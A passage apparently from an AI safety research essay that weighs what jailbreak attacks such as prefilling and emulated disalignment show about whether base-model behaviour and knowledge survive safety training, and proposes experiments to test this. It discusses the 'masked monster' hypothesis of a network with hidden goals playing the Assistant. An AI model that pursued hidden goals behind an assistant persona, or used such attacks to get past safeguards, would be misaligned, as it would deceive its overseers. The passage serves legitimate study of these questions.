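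No specialists checked whether the harmful answers in the main attack studies were correct, so even prefilling gives only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge. The internal comparisons by Du and colleagues support the knowledge claim more directly, but only for simple facts.

Among the attacks, prefilling gives the best evidence about whether the base model's conditional probabilities survive safety training, provided that both models are also measured on the same text. Similar attack success rates are not enough to show that the probabilities match. Emulated disalignment is the clearest case of an attack that succeeds without recovering base-model behaviour, because it samples from a distribution that belongs to neither the base model nor the aligned one.

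None of the attacks supports the claim that the model has text prediction as a goal. A model can make accurate predictions without preferring a predictable future, just as a weather model can forecast rain without preferring rain. Pre-training does not reward a model for making text more predictable, because it scores predictions on existing text, which the model cannot change.

Marks and colleagues describe two views of where an assistant's goals might be. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the other, which they illustrate with a masked monster, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. Prefilling would work in either case, so its success doesn't show which view is right.

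Trained assistants become more certain when they continue their own writing. This effect seems to come from the later stages of training, so even if it showed that they aim for predictable text, that aim would not be left over from pre-training.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

To test whether safety training changed the conditional probabilities, researchers need a comparison model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. Without one, they cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of learning to act as an assistant. Alpaca and the safety-trained Beaver, one of the pairs used to test emulated disalignment, come close to meeting this need. An experimenter could prefill Beaver's answers, let it write several hundred tokens, and measure how far Alpaca's predictions differ on that text. If safety training had changed only the opening, the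 two models would soon make almost the same predictions and would be equally likely to break off and refuse. A lasting difference in how often they refuse would show that safety training had also changed behaviour later in the answer.

Prefilling responses with harmless openings could help test whether the base model survives or the assistant is staying consistent with its own text. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and the prefilled opening reads like the start of a personal food blog. Such web pages often continue with a family story and end with readers' comments. An assistant with new dispositions might keep the friendly tone but move on to the ingredients. If aligned models followed the web pattern as closely as their base versions did, across many kinds of document, that would be much stronger evidence that the base model survives than another high attack success rate.

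Testing whether knowledge survives safety training requires a different comparison, with a model that never had the knowledge. Researchers could pre-train two similar models, one without any text on a chosen subject, and give both the same safety training. They could then prefill the models' answers to questions on the subject and have specialists check whether the answers were correct. They could also fine-tune both models on the subject and count how many examples each one needed. Jain and colleagues found that hidden abilities return after very little training, so if the model that had seen the subject in pre-training needed far fewer examples, this would show that safety training had left the knowledge in place.

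The claim that a model aims to predict text is the hardest to test, because the model expresses any choice by predicting tokens. An experiment would have to let the model influence which text it continues later, and give it a task that it would do worse by choosing the more predictable text. If a base or aligned model kept choosing that text, even when nothing in the context made the choice likely, this would be the first real evidence of such an aim.
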